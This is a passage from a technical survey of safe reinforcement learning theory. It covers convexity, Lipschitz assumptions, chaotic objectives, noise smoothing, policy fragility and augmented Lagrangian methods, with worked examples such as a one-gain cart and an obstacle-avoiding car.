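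With 100 equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and R = 5 (which allows action probabilities up to 99.3%), their bound on M is about 200 million. A sharper estimate for two actions gives 1.5 million, and the number of iterations in the proof grows with the square of M. The guarantee is weakest for nearly deterministic policies, which are often the ones a safety constraint requires. The robot example has the same weakness even when the policy is written directly as probabilities. Since q = h/x, the inverse becomes more sensitive to h as the shortcut becomes rare. At x = 0.01, a change of 0.001 in h moves q by 0.1. Neural networks violate the condition more severely, since many settings of the weights give the same policy.

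Hidden convexity can also fail before the policy is parameterised. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) considers a policy that has to serve several possible environments because the true one is unknown. Suppose the robot might be at a second site, where both routes lead past the workers. Averaging the occupancies of the two safe policies from the start of this section, (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), gives a result that corresponds to q = 0.4 at the first site and q = 0.625 at the second. The robot can't tell which site it is at, so it must use the same q at both, and no policy produces both averages. The set of joint occupancy measures is therefore not convex, and global convergence is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee returns only in the limit, as accumulating data identify the true environment.

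## Continuous control, from the linear regulator to the acrobot

The delivery robot had only a few states and actions. A walking robot has joint angles, speeds and motor torques that can take any value in a range, and its policy turns measurements into torques many times a second. In such problems, instability can also make the assumptions fail. A policy's cost usually changes smoothly with its parameters if small disturbances die out under that policy, but if they grow, a tiny change in the parameters can lead to completely different behaviour a few seconds later.

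### A cart with one gain

In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost of each step is quadratic in both. In the smallest version, a cart is at distance x from its target, and an action u changes that distance to x′ = x + u. The cost of each step is x² + u². The policy is u = −kx, and the gain k is its only parameter.

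Every step multiplies the distance by 1 − k. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²)(1 + (1−k)² + (1−k)⁴ + …) = (1 + k²)/(2k − k²)

for k between 0 and 2. It is lowest at k ≈ 0.618, where C ≈ 1.618, and it goes to infinity at both ends. At k = 0 the cart never moves, and at k = 2 it jumps from one side of the target to the other forever.

This cost, 1/(2k) + 5/(2(2−k)) − 1, is strongly convex without any regulariser, because its second derivative, 1/k³ + 5/(2−k)³, never drops below 4.8. It is not globally Lipschitz, because its slope is about −5,000 at k = 0.01 and steepens without limit as k approaches 0.

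A Lipschitz constant does exist on any set of gains whose cost stays below a bound, though it rises quickly with the bound:

| Cost at most | Range of gains | Lipschitz constant L | Smoothness constant β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 to 1 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.051 to 1.77 | 188 | 7,300 |
| 100 | 0.005 to 1.98 | 19,900 | 7.9 million |

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, explain why this is enough for training. They call a cost coercive if it goes to infinity whenever the gain approaches the edge of the stabilising range or grows without limit. The gains with cost at or below a given bound then form a closed and bounded set, on which the curvature has a maximum. If the step is small enough for that curvature, gradient descent lowers the cost at every update, so the gain stays in the set and every policy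 is stable.

The step size matters a lot here. At a gain of k = 1/3 the slope is −3.6, so a step size of 1/28 moves the gain to 0.46, which is an improvement. A step size of 0.5 moves it to 2.13, and the cart then gets 13% further from its target at every time step.

### Several dimensions

With several state variables, the gain becomes a matrix K, the policy is u = −Kx, and the cost need not be convex in K. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three state variables in which two gain matrices have finite cost but their average has infinite cost.

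As with the delivery robot, two safe policies can have an unsafe average. This is easier to check in two dimensions. Suppose the policy can set the next state to any linear function of the current one. One policy sets x₁′ = 4x₂ and x₂′ = 0, and another sets x₁′ = 0 and x₂′ = 4x₁. Each brings any starting state to zero within two steps. Their average sets x₁′ = 2x₂ and x₂′ = 2x₁, which doubles the size of the state at every step.

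Fazel and colleagues prove that gradient descent still finds the best policy, because the cost satisfies gradient domination in its squared (PL) form. If each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, then

C(K) − C(K⋆) ≤ ‖Σ⋆‖/(σ₀² r) · ‖∇C(K)‖².

Here r is the smallest eigenvalue of R, and Σ⋆ is the sum over all steps of the average of xxᵀ under the best policy K⋆. The number σ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ at the start, so it is positive only if the starting states vary in every direction. This is the continuous version of the tabular requirement that training start some episodes next to the workers.

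Given a starting policy that stabilises the system, exact gradient descent then reduces the error by a constant factor per step. Fazel and colleagues also cover the case where the equations of motion are unknown. Their method simulates slightly altered policy matrices and estimates the gradient from the resulting costs. The number of simulated runs it needs is polynomial in the problem's constants. As Hu and colleagues point out, each altered matrix must also stabilise the system, so the alterations must be small when the current matrix is near the edge of the stabilising set.

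Hambly, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Policy Gradient Methods for the Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator*, later proved the same kind of convergence for a finite horizon with random disturbances, and showed that a projected version converges when the problem has constraints. Other researchers, whose results Hu and colleagues survey, have also used policy optimisation to find the initial stabilising policy. They start with heavy discounting, which keeps the cost of an unstable policy finite, and gradually reduce the discounting.

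How much of the safety argument from the first section survives? That argument needed strong convexity to turn a small Lagrangian error into a small distance from the solution. In LQR another fact does the job. Fazel and colleagues have an exact formula for the difference in cost between two policies, and at the optimum it implies

C(K) − C(K⋆) ≥ σ₀ r ‖K − K⋆‖².

A limit on a second quadratic cost, such as motor effort, can be handled in the same way. The Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is a weighted sum of two quadratic costs, so minimising it is another LQR problem with a single best matrix. The dual function is therefore differentiable, and if some policy satisfies the limit strictly, the duality gap is zero. A policy within ε of the lowest Lagrangian value at the best multiplier lies within √(ε/(σ₀r)) of the constrained solution, with r now taken from the Lagrangian. For small ε, multiplying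 this distance by the Lipschitz constant near the solution gives a bound on how far the policy exceeds the limit.

For the cart, suppose the aim is to minimise the sum of x² while keeping the sum of u² below 0.447. The best multiplier is 1, the Lagrangian is C(k) minus a constant, and the solution is k = 0.618. With ε = 0.005, the gain is within 0.071 of this value, and the effort exceeds its limit by at most 0.08 (the true worst case is 0.044). So for a fully observed linear system, the guarantee holds without convexity or a global Lipschitz constant.

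### What partial observation takes away

Sensors often measure only part of the state, such as a position but not a speed. In the linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the controller sees only a noisy reading y and needs some memory to make up for it. With one number of memory, ξ, the controller is

ξ′ = aξ + by, u = cξ,

and training adjusts a, b and c. Doubling b and halving c doubles the number in memory but leaves every action unchanged. The cost therefore depends on b and c only through their product, and several useful properties fail at once.

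- Each optimal controller belongs to a curve of equally good ones, so the cost is not strongly convex even right next to an optimum.
- The parameter b can grow without limit at constant cost, so the cost is not coercive. The curvature in c grows like b², so a bound on the cost no longer gives a smoothness constant.
- Gradient domination fails. If the system is stable by itself, a controller with b = c = 0 does nothing, and changing either number alone still does nothing. The gradient is zero although better controllers exist.

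Hu and colleagues plot an example in which, for the best value of a, the optimal controllers are all those with bc ≈ −0.137. These controllers form two separate curves, one with b positive and one with b negative.

The set of stabilising controllers can also be disconnected. With full observation it is connected, so small steps can lead from any stabilising policy to the best one. If the controller has memory of the same size as the state, the set has at most two pieces, and every controller in one has a counterpart in the other that acts identically. For controllers without memory, *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021) cites cases where the number of pieces is exponential. A gradient method that starts in a piece that doesn't contain the best controller can reach that controller only by passing through unstable ones.

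According to *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2022), a point with zero gradient is still globally optimal if its controller is minimal, meaning that no part of its memory is redundant. The do-nothing controller is not minimal, and the paper adds random perturbations to gradient descent to escape points like it, though Hu and colleagues noted in their survey that nobody had yet bounded the total number of steps. In *On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control*, Duan, Cao and colleagues (2022) study a related problem in which rescaling the memory does change the cost. They prove that this problem has only one observable controller with zero gradient, so if a gradient method reaches such a controller, that controller is known to be optimal.

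In H-infinity control, a form of robust control, the cost is the worst total over all disturbances of a given size. With full observation, this cost is coercive and locally Lipschitz, but it can be nondifferentiable, even at the optimum. A subgradient method designed for such functions still converges to the global optimum, although Hu and colleagues report no convergence rate.

Safety is harder to guarantee in a mixed design, which minimises an average cost while requiring a fixed level of robustness. The cost can remain finite at the edge of the robust set, so reducing it by plain descent no longer guarantees that the controller stays inside. Researchers have nevertheless proved global convergence for suitably modified updates.

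### Why chaos makes the objective rough

Under a linear policy, a disturbance to the cart eventually either dies out or keeps growing. Nonlinear systems can also be chaotic, meaning that nearby runs separate exponentially while both stay within a bounded region. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) works out how chaos affects the objective.

Suppose two runs under the same deterministic policy start from states that differ by a tiny amount δ. If the difference after t steps is about δe^(λt), the rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the largest such rate over all directions of the initial difference, in the limit of small δ and long times. From here on, λ means this maximal exponent, not the multiplier. For the cart, λ is ln|1 − k|, which is negative for every stabilising gain.

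To describe roughness, mathematicians use a weaker version of the Lipschitz condition. A function J is Hölder continuous at θ with exponent α if

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ c‖θ′ − θ‖^α

for some constant c and all θ′ near θ. With α = 1 this is a local Lipschitz condition. With α below 1, the slope between two points may grow without limit as they approach each other.

Wang and colleagues assume that the states stay in a bounded region and that the dynamics, costs and policy are locally Lipschitz. They derive their exponent by splitting the discounted sum of costs into two parts.

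1. After t steps, the two runs are at most about δe^(λt) apart, and their costs differ by at most a constant times that.
2. Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, so step t contributes at most a constant times δe^((λ + ln γ)t).
3. At time T = ln(1/δ)/λ the difference δe^(λT) reaches 1, and the two runs have nothing to do with each other any more. From then on, only the bound on the costs is of use, and the rest of the sum is at most a constant times γᵀ.
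4. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the contributions before T grow from step to step. Their sum is then about as large as the last one, which is also a constant times γᵀ.
5. Inserting T gives γᵀ = δ^(−ln γ/λ), so the Hölder exponent is α = −ln γ/λ.

If λ is less than −ln γ, the discount factor shrinks faster than the separation grows, so the sum is proportional to δ and the objective is locally Lipschitz. Wang and colleagues extend the exponent from changes in the starting state to changes in the parameters by writing the difference between two policies' costs as a discounted sum of one-step differences.

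With λ = 0.5, the exponent α is 0.21 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. If the constraint were Lipschitz, bringing the parameters a million times closer to those of a policy that satisfies the cost limit would reduce the bound on the violation by the same factor. The same change reduces the bound by 95% with α = 0.21 and by only 24% with α = 0.02.

### A floor on regularity, and what the experiments add

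The theorem limits how rough the objective can be but does not prove that it is rough. If every action has the same reward, for instance, the objective is flat no matter how chaotic the system is. Evidence of roughness therefore has to come from examples.

A simplified version of an example in the paper starts at s = 0 and moves by s′ = 1.65s + b, with s kept between −1 and 1. The policy parameter is b, the cost per step is |s|, and λ = ln 1.65 ≈ 0.5. With b = 0, s stays at 0 and the total cost is zero. With b = 10⁻¹², s grows by at least 65% per step and reaches 1 after 55 steps. At γ = 0.99 the total cost is then about 59, out of a possible maximum of about 100. But this example is not chaotic, and its total cost is a rough function of b only at b = 0.

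Wang and colleagues use the logistic map, s′ = θs(1 − s), a standard example of chaos, to show an objective that is rough over a whole range of θ. They start at s = 0.9, penalise s² plus a small term for the action θs, and plot the total penalty for θ between 3.3 and 3.9. The curve becomes more jagged as γ rises, and at high γ it fluctuates sharply even within a very small interval of θ. They describe the whole range as chaotic, somewhat loosely, since the onset of chaos in this map is usually put at around θ = 3.57. Near the top of the range, λ is about 0.5, the value used above.

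They then tested three simulated machines with small neural networks as policies:

- an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic;
- an acrobot, which is a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and is known for chaos;
- a hopper, which is a one-legged jumping robot.

For each machine, they drew random weights and estimated the policy gradient at those weights. They then moved along the gradient in tiny steps (of size 10⁻⁷ for the two pendulums) and recorded the cost of the policy without noise. In a second test, they drew many weight vectors around the first one, with standard deviation σ, and measured how the variance of the cost depended on σ. If the objective is Lipschitz, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², so a plot of the log variance against ln σ should have a slope of about 2 or more.

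At γ = 0.9 the pendulum's slope was 1.98, so the cost looked Lipschitz. The acrobot's Hölder exponent was about 0.43, and the hopper's slope was far below 2. As the theory predicts, discounting affected smoothness, and the hopper's cost went from almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 to no visible smoothness at γ = 0.99.

These tests used random weights, so they describe the beginning of training better than the end. Testing finitely many points also cannot prove that a function has no derivative. But the tests do show that a local slope can be useless for predicting the cost, even at step sizes as small as 10⁻⁷.

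Roughness of this kind also rules out convexity. A finite convex function is locally Lipschitz in the interior of its domain, so an objective with a true Hölder exponent below 1 at some point is not convex near that point. Adding a quadratic penalty, however large, can't make it convex, because the penalty is itself locally Lipschitz and leaves the roughness in place. In the earlier cases, by contrast, a large enough penalty always produced strong convexity, although it distorted the problem.

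### Finite horizons

In practice every episode ends, and Wang and colleagues note that a sum over finitely many steps is differentiable if the dynamics, costs and policy are. Their plots show sums over only 1,000 steps, so the curves are smooth at a fine enough scale wherever the simulator is differentiable.

This is of little practical help because the Lipschitz constant can be enormous. Over a horizon of H steps, it can grow like e^((λ + ln γ)H). With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that is a factor of about 18,000 for 20 steps, 10²¹ for 100 steps and 10²¹² for 1,000 steps. The cost is bounded, so a slope anywhere near that last figure could last only over a distance far below a computer's rounding error. A proof that needs only "some Lipschitz constant" would still hold, but any step size or safety margin computed from that constant would be effectively zero.

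Real simulators can also violate the differentiability condition. To save time, training code often ends an episode as soon as the robot falls over. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that ending episodes early adds discontinuities to the objective. A jump in the cost rules out a Lipschitz constant for any horizon.

### Smoothing by noise in the policy

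A good reply to all this is that most policy-gradient methods train a stochastic policy, adding random noise to each action, and averaging over that noise smooths the objective. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) examined this effect in simulated walking and hopping tasks by comparing the curvature of the objective at different noise levels.

*Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) explains how randomness in a policy smooths the objective. In a given state, let Q(a) be the expected discounted return after taking action a. If the policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of Q(a) is a blurred copy of Q that is smooth in m, however jagged Q is. As a function of m and σ², this average solves the heat equation, which describes how temperature differences even out. The variance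 σ² corresponds to time, so more noise has the same effect as letting heat spread for longer.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If |Q| is at most M, the slope of the blurred function is at most 0.8M/σ. Adding up over discounted steps, the return changes by at most

0.8M/(σ(1−γ))

times the largest change in the mean action. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, M is 100, and with σ = 0.05 the constant is 160,000. This is large but far from 10²¹², and it holds for chaotic systems and infinite horizons. Fixed action noise therefore restores the Lipschitz assumption, provided the mean action is itself Lipschitz in the weights. (For a network with two or more layers, that requires bounded weights.) It does nothing for convexity.

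As the noise shrinks, the constant grows like 1/σ and the bound on the curvature like 1/σ². The policies people want to deploy on robots are usually deterministic, so training has to move towards σ = 0, where both become infinite. If σ is one of the trained parameters, optimisation also pushes it towards 0. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single state, the blurred objective has no strict local maximum at any positive σ. They also show that recovering the original objective from the blurred one is an ill-posed problem, because an arbitrarily small error in the blurred objective can change the solution completely or leave no solution.

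With a large σ, however, the blurred problem may have a different solution from the original. The 2024 paper trained a hopper to stand still at four noise levels, with five random seeds each. Training was stable at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 but failed at 0.005 and 5. With σ = 0.05, the cost was jagged around the initial policy and smooth around the trained one, which suggests that training had moved the policy into a stable region.

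Training did worse on a simulated drone with two propellers. The drone needs equal thrust from both to hover level, and the slightest difference flips it, so the return has a narrow spike at the best policy. The researchers started training from this policy. Its performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered, because averaging over the noise had removed the spike. The drone is not chaotic, so the problem also occurs outside chaotic systems.

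Smoothing has a further drawback for safety constraints, because the limit applies to the noisy policy's average cost and the deterministic policy may do worse. Suppose an action causes harm if it falls within 0.005 of some value. A policy with σ = 0.05 centred on that value causes harm 8% of the time, which satisfies a 10% limit. If an engineer removes the noise for deployment, the policy causes harm every time.

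### How a small update can make a safe policy unsafe

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) gives the most reassuring picture of whether trained networks sit in rough regions or training leads out of them. It compares choosing a simulated robot's torques directly at every moment with training a policy network to control it, for episodes of 1 to 20 seconds. The landscape for direct torques became noisier as episodes got longer, but the landscape for networks had almost spherical optima, which is about as close as a plot can come to looking strongly convex.

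In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) measured how single updates change the return of 600 policies that three popular algorithms had produced for a simulated four-legged robot. They applied 1,000 different updates separately to each policy and ran each updated policy for 1,000 steps. The policies and the simulator were deterministic, so any variation in return came from the parameters. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. Policies with the same average return differed widely in how often these drops occurred.

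In most pairs Rahn and colleagues examined, a failing policy and a successful one from the same neighbourhood collected reward at the same rate until the failing one made a misstep and fell or got stuck. They describe such policies as being "on the edge of failure".

The training loss can be smooth even where the reward is jagged. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert controller for a walking robot. The training loss measured only how closely each action matched the expert's, and it was nearly linear in the weights around a given network. In the same region, the reward over 1,000 steps was jagged and swung widely from one update to the next. More data, larger networks and standard regularisation did not remove the swings, but averaging the weights over recent updates greatly reduced them with almost no extra computation.

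These findings and the spherical optima can both be right, since an objective can be bowl-shaped overall but rough at a fine scale. The overall shape may be enough for a method that only needs to move in a good direction on average. But a safety limit has to hold for the particular policy that someone deploys, so the fine scale matters too.

Similar drops occur outside robotics. *Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted the reward of game-playing networks along the direction of the policy gradient. In some games, including Pong, the reward rose briefly and then fell sharply. The paper suggested that training sometimes steps too far and falls off these cliffs. It also compared a standard algorithm's performance at the cliffs with its performance elsewhere, to check that the cliffs were not an artefact of plotting.

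Recent work tries to steer training towards regions where returns vary less after an update. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, penalise heavy tails in the predicted distribution of returns. They compared their method with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, by measuring the standard deviation of returns after a single further update. It was lower than PPO's for a two-legged walker (196 against 799) and the hopper (58 against 234), but higher for HalfCheetah (413 against 265).

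The training algorithm also affects how far a policy's weights can be perturbed before it loses its task. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found that policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated perturbations 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of losing the task. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights, so they improve the average return over a neighbourhood of weights. This averaging is again a form of smoothing, applied to the weights instead of the actions, and it probably explains why the policies tolerate larger perturbations.

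The linear regulator and the acrobot pose different risks. The cart's cost rises steeply as its gain approaches 2 (it is about 250 at k = 1.99), so monitoring the cost gives warning before the policy becomes unstable. A walking robot close to failure can have an excellent return and a safety cost well under its limit, yet one more update or other small change to the weights can make it fall.

An engineer can detect this by testing policies one update away from the current one, but not by testing the current policy alone. If one update in ten leads to a failure, an engineer who tries 22 independent updates has a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rahn and colleagues advise against deploying the last policy in training by default. Within a single training run, they could usually move between policies of similar return without crossing a region of low return, and they used this to find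 policies that performed about as well but failed less often after an update.

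## Augmented Lagrangian methods and local convexity near an optimum

Global convexity did not hold for the delivery robot or for most of the control problems. A more defensible claim is that training may need convexity only near the final policy. A penalty on the constraint violation may supply this local convexity, and provably does so for smooth problems with a well-behaved optimum. This is probably the best argument for using convex theory on a non-convex problem.

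### A quadratic penalty on the violation

The ordinary Lagrangian adds a price times the violation to the objective. The augmented Lagrangian also adds a multiple of the squared violation. For an equality constraint g(θ) = 0 it is

ℒ_κ(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ g(θ) + (κ/2) g(θ)²,

where κ > 0 is the penalty weight. For an inequality constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 the standard form is

ℒ_κ(θ, λ) = f(θ) + (1/2κ)(max{0, λ + κg(θ)}² − λ²).

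The two expressions agree as long as λ + κg(θ) is positive. When it is negative, extra slack no longer lowers the second expression. The classical algorithm minimises ℒ_κ in θ, replaces λ with λ + κg(θ) (or with zero if that value is negative and the constraint is an inequality), and repeats. According to *Convergence of Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Composite Optimization Problems* (2023), Hestenes and Powell introduced the method independently. The squared violation is zero wherever the constraint holds with equality, so unlike a penalty on the parameters, it does not move the solution.

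Consider minimising x² − y² subject to y = 0. The solution is (0, 0), with multiplier 0. The ordinary Lagrangian, x² − y² + λy, curves downward in y and falls without limit whatever λ is. The duality gap is infinite, and gradient descent runs away from the solution. The augmented Lagrangian is

x² + (κ/2 − 1)y² + λy,

with curvature 2 in x and κ − 2 in y. Any penalty weight above 2 makes it strongly convex.

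To converge, the classical algorithm needs a little more than convex subproblems. For a given λ the minimiser has y = −λ/(κ − 2), so the next multiplier is −2λ/(κ − 2). With κ = 3 the multiplier doubles in size every round, even though each subproblem is convex. With κ = 22 it shrinks tenfold, and with κ = 202 a hundredfold. But a heavier penalty also makes each subproblem harder to solve. The ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature is 0.1 at κ = 22 and 0.01 at κ = 202, and gradient descent needed about 46 and 461 steps at those ratios in the first section.

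### Why a large enough penalty works

The general theorem needs two conditions at the solution θ⋆. One is the usual constraint qualification, which requires the gradients of the active constraints (those that hold with equality) to be linearly independent. With a single constraint, this means its gradient is not zero.

The second-order sufficient condition requires a multiplier λ⋆ at which the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian vanishes, and positive curvature of that Lagrangian in every direction that runs along the constraint surface. Curvature in other directions may be negative, as it is for y in the example. (With inequalities, the directions to check are those along which, to first order, the constraints still hold and the objective does not rise.)

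Take one equality constraint with gradient a at θ⋆, and let H be the Hessian of the ordinary Lagrangian there. Differentiating the penalty twice gives κaaᵀ plus a term proportional to g(θ⋆), which is zero. The augmented Lagrangian therefore has the Hessian

H + κaaᵀ.

Now split any direction into a part u along the constraint surface and a part of length s along a. Suppose the curvature of H along the surface is at least m > 0, and no eigenvalue of H is larger than M in size. The curvature in the combined direction is then at least

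m‖u‖² − 2M‖u‖|s| + (κ‖a‖² − M)s²,

which is positive for every nonzero direction once κ‖a‖² exceeds M + M²/m. For x² − y² this bound gives 4 where 2 is enough. If second derivatives are continuous, the curvature stays positive in some neighbourhood of θ⋆.

The formula requires a large penalty weight when m is small. With M = 10, ‖a‖ = 1 and m = 0.01, the weight must be about 10,000. With m = 0, no penalty weight is enough. A neural network usually has directions in parameter space that leave the policy unchanged, so neither f nor g changes along them and the penalty cannot add curvature there.

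Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that, once the penalty weight passes a threshold, gradient descent in θ and ascent in λ can converge to any strict local solution that meets the regularity conditions. The ordinary Lagrangian does not guarantee this. But the penalty alone does not create local convexity. *Strong Variational Sufficiency for Nonlinear Semidefinite Programming and its Implications* (2022) cites a theorem of Rockafellar that, for a class covering ordinary inequality constraints, this kind of local convexity is equivalent to a strong version of the second-order condition.

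### What local convexity recovers

Most of the benefits described in the first section also hold inside the neighbourhood. The solution is unique there. A small error in the augmented Lagrangian at λ⋆ again implies a small constraint violation, with μ now the local curvature and L a local Lipschitz constant. Small changes to the problem cause small changes to the solution. If the constraint in the example becomes y = 0.01, the solution moves to (0, 0.01) and the multiplier to 0.02.

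The survey *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) gives a theorem that, for any q between 0 and 1, a large enough penalty weight reduces the error to at most q times its previous value each round. If the weight grows without limit, convergence is faster than any fixed factor. According to *Second-order optimality conditions for bilevel programs* (2023), Bertsekas's original proof assumed independent gradients, the second-order condition and a positive multiplier for every active constraint, but Fernández and Solodov later needed only the second-order condition. The starting multiplier must still be close to the right one.

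The augmented Lagrangian also helps in the delivery robot example. At the optimal multiplier, even the policy that injures someone on every trip minimises the ordinary Lagrangian. The augmented version adds (κ/2)(h − 0.25)², where h is the probability of harm and 0.25 is its limit. Only h = 0.25 minimises this term, and a policy whose augmented Lagrangian is within ε of the minimum exceeds the limit by at most √(2ε/κ).

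The penalty also damps the oscillations in harm and the multiplier. With κ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, their amplitude halves about every 140 steps. The regularised multiplier of Montenegro and colleagues damps them equally fast, but harm settles at 0.35 with their method and at 0.25 with the penalty. With κ = 1, the amplitude halves about every 13 steps.

### An obstacle with two ways around it

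Suppose a car approaches an obstacle two metres wide, and its policy sets a single number a, the distance in metres by which the car has moved sideways when it gets there. Negative values are to the left. Treating the car as a point, it is safe if |a| ≥ 1, or g(a) = 1 − a² ≤ 0. The objective is to keep the detour a² small. There are two solutions, a = −1 and a = 1, both with multiplier 1, and both satisfy the two conditions. At that multiplier, the augmented Lagrangian for a² up to 1 + 1/κ is

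1 + (κ/2)(1 − a²)².

Its second derivative, κ(6a² − 2), is positive where |a| is above 0.58 and negative below that. The function has two minima with a local maximum between them, and the starting point determines which minimum training reaches. If the left route had a small extra cost, a = −1 would no longer be the best policy, but training could still end at a local optimum close to it.

Raising κ makes the valleys steeper but does not change the width of their convex parts. More generally, the definition of local convexity in *Local Convergence Analysis of ADMM for Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) allows a different neighbourhood for each penalty weight and sets no minimum size. For a network with bounded rewards and costs, the first section's argument about bounded convex functions still rules out a neighbourhood that covers the whole parameter space.

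Local convexity also guarantees nothing about the policies produced on the way to the optimum. If training starts at a = 0.1 and moves right in small steps, every policy collides until a reaches 1. At a = 0 the gradient is zero, so a policy that starts in the middle keeps driving into the obstacle. The analysis also assumes the cost is twice differentiable, which the rough costs of chaotic systems may not be.

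### ALaM's convexity assumption

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the local argument to deep reinforcement learning. Its method, ALaM, is for state-wise constraints, which must hold from every starting state. A limit on expected cost, by contrast, lets a policy be dangerous from some starting states if it is safe from enough others. The paper expresses the state-wise constraint with a feasibility function F^π(x), which is zero or negative exactly when policy π, starting from state x, never enters the unsafe region. One example is the discounted number of future steps in that region.

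Each state then needs its own multiplier, so a second neural network outputs λ(x). An earlier method trained such a network by gradient ascent, and it oscillated. ALaM adds the quadratic penalty at every state and trains the multiplier network by regression towards the classical update, max{0, λ(x) + κF^π(x)}. Zhang and colleagues say the penalty creates local convexity around the optimum and so stabilises training.

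The convergence proof assumes, instead of local convexity, that the return is concave in the deterministic policy π and that F^π(x) is convex in π for every x. It also assumes that the networks can represent the required functions exactly and that each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers. Under these assumptions, the multipliers converge (in a weak sense) to an optimal set, and every limit point of the policies is safe and globally optimal.

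The proof uses convexity mainly in one step. The policy that minimises the augmented Lagrangian at the old multipliers has zero gradient in the ordinary Lagrangian at the new ones. In a convex problem, zero gradient means a global minimum, which the proof uses to show that the multipliers never move further from any optimal set. This step fails for x² − y² because the ordinary Lagrangian has no minimum. The proof's convexity assumption therefore excludes the negative curvature that local convexity is supposed to repair.

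The convexity assumption fails in ordinary driving when an obstacle is in the middle of the road. Steering two metres left or two metres right is safe, but the average of the two policies drives straight into the obstacle. If F were convex, it would be zero or negative at the average, because it is zero or negative at both safe policies. A different feasibility function would not help, because every feasibility function is by definition positive exactly for the policies that collide. The assumption can therefore hold only if the set of safe deterministic policies is convex.

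The proof's continuity assumption fails for the same obstacle. A policy can steer left from some starting distances and right from others, in alternating strips. As the strips get narrower, such policies converge, in the weak sense that the proof uses, to driving straight ahead. The assumption requires their feasibility functions to converge to that of the limit, but they don't, because every policy in the sequence is safe and the limit policy hits the obstacle.

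Other work gets convexity by moving to occupancy measures, but Zhang and colleagues say that infinitely many multipliers and state-wise constraints make this hard. They instead assume convexity, calling it necessary to guarantee a global saddle point, a policy and multipliers that are each optimal given the other. It is more accurate to call the assumption sufficient, because the delivery robot has a saddle point at p = 1, q = 0.25 and λ = 1 although neither its objective nor its constraint is convex in p and q.

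The implementation departs from the theory in several ways. It builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a stochastic policy. The networks have two hidden layers of 256 units with a piecewise linear activation, so they have kinks where second derivatives do not exist. The penalty weight stops growing at 5. Zhang and colleagues also relax the constraint from F ≤ 0 to F ≤ 0.1 to avoid overcautious policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state can meet the relaxed limit even if it is certain to lead to one unsafe step 230 steps later.

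They tested the method on eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five random seeds each. Averaged over the last tenth of training and all tasks, its results had the best combination of return and cost among the eight algorithms compared, and the narrowest confidence intervals. The earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly. When they replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the penalty, oscillations increased, so the penalty alone does not explain the stability. The results are good evidence that the algorithm works on these tasks, but they are not evidence of local convexity, because the experiments did not measure curvature. The costs are also averages per episode, so they cannot show whether a limit held from every state.

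### The same method in occupancy measures

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid the convexity assumption in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, a different paper from the one on entropy regularisation discussed earlier. They treat the usual constraint on expected cost, with finitely many states and actions and stochastic policies. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, and the square of a linear function is convex. The augmented Lagrangian is therefore convex in the occupancy measure for every penalty weight, even though it is not convex in the policy. Averaging the occupancy measures of the two ways around the obstacle gives a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time, which is safe.

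The proof has an outer and an inner part. In outer round t, a solver must return a policy whose augmented Lagrangian value is within about 1/t² of the best over all policies. That policy's occupancy measure is equally close to optimal in value, because the augmented Lagrangian has the same value for a policy and its occupancy measure. Standard theory for convex problems with linear constraints then implies that, after T rounds, the final policy's loss of return and constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. These bounds hold for the final policy itself, so the method does not need to store a mixture of old policies.

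Most of the difficulty is now in solving the subproblems. The penalty makes the effective reward depend on how much cost the current policy incurs, so the usual equations for a fixed reward do not apply. For tabular policies, Lu and colleagues use a projected gradient method and analyse it using hidden convexity, assuming that every state has a positive starting probability. Round t takes about t² inner steps, and reaching error ε takes about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total, so a tenfold smaller error takes a million times as many. The constants are also large. With 100 equally likely starting states, two actions and γ = 0.99, the bound is more than 10¹⁸ inner steps to solve one subproblem to within 1 on a return scale of 0 to 100.

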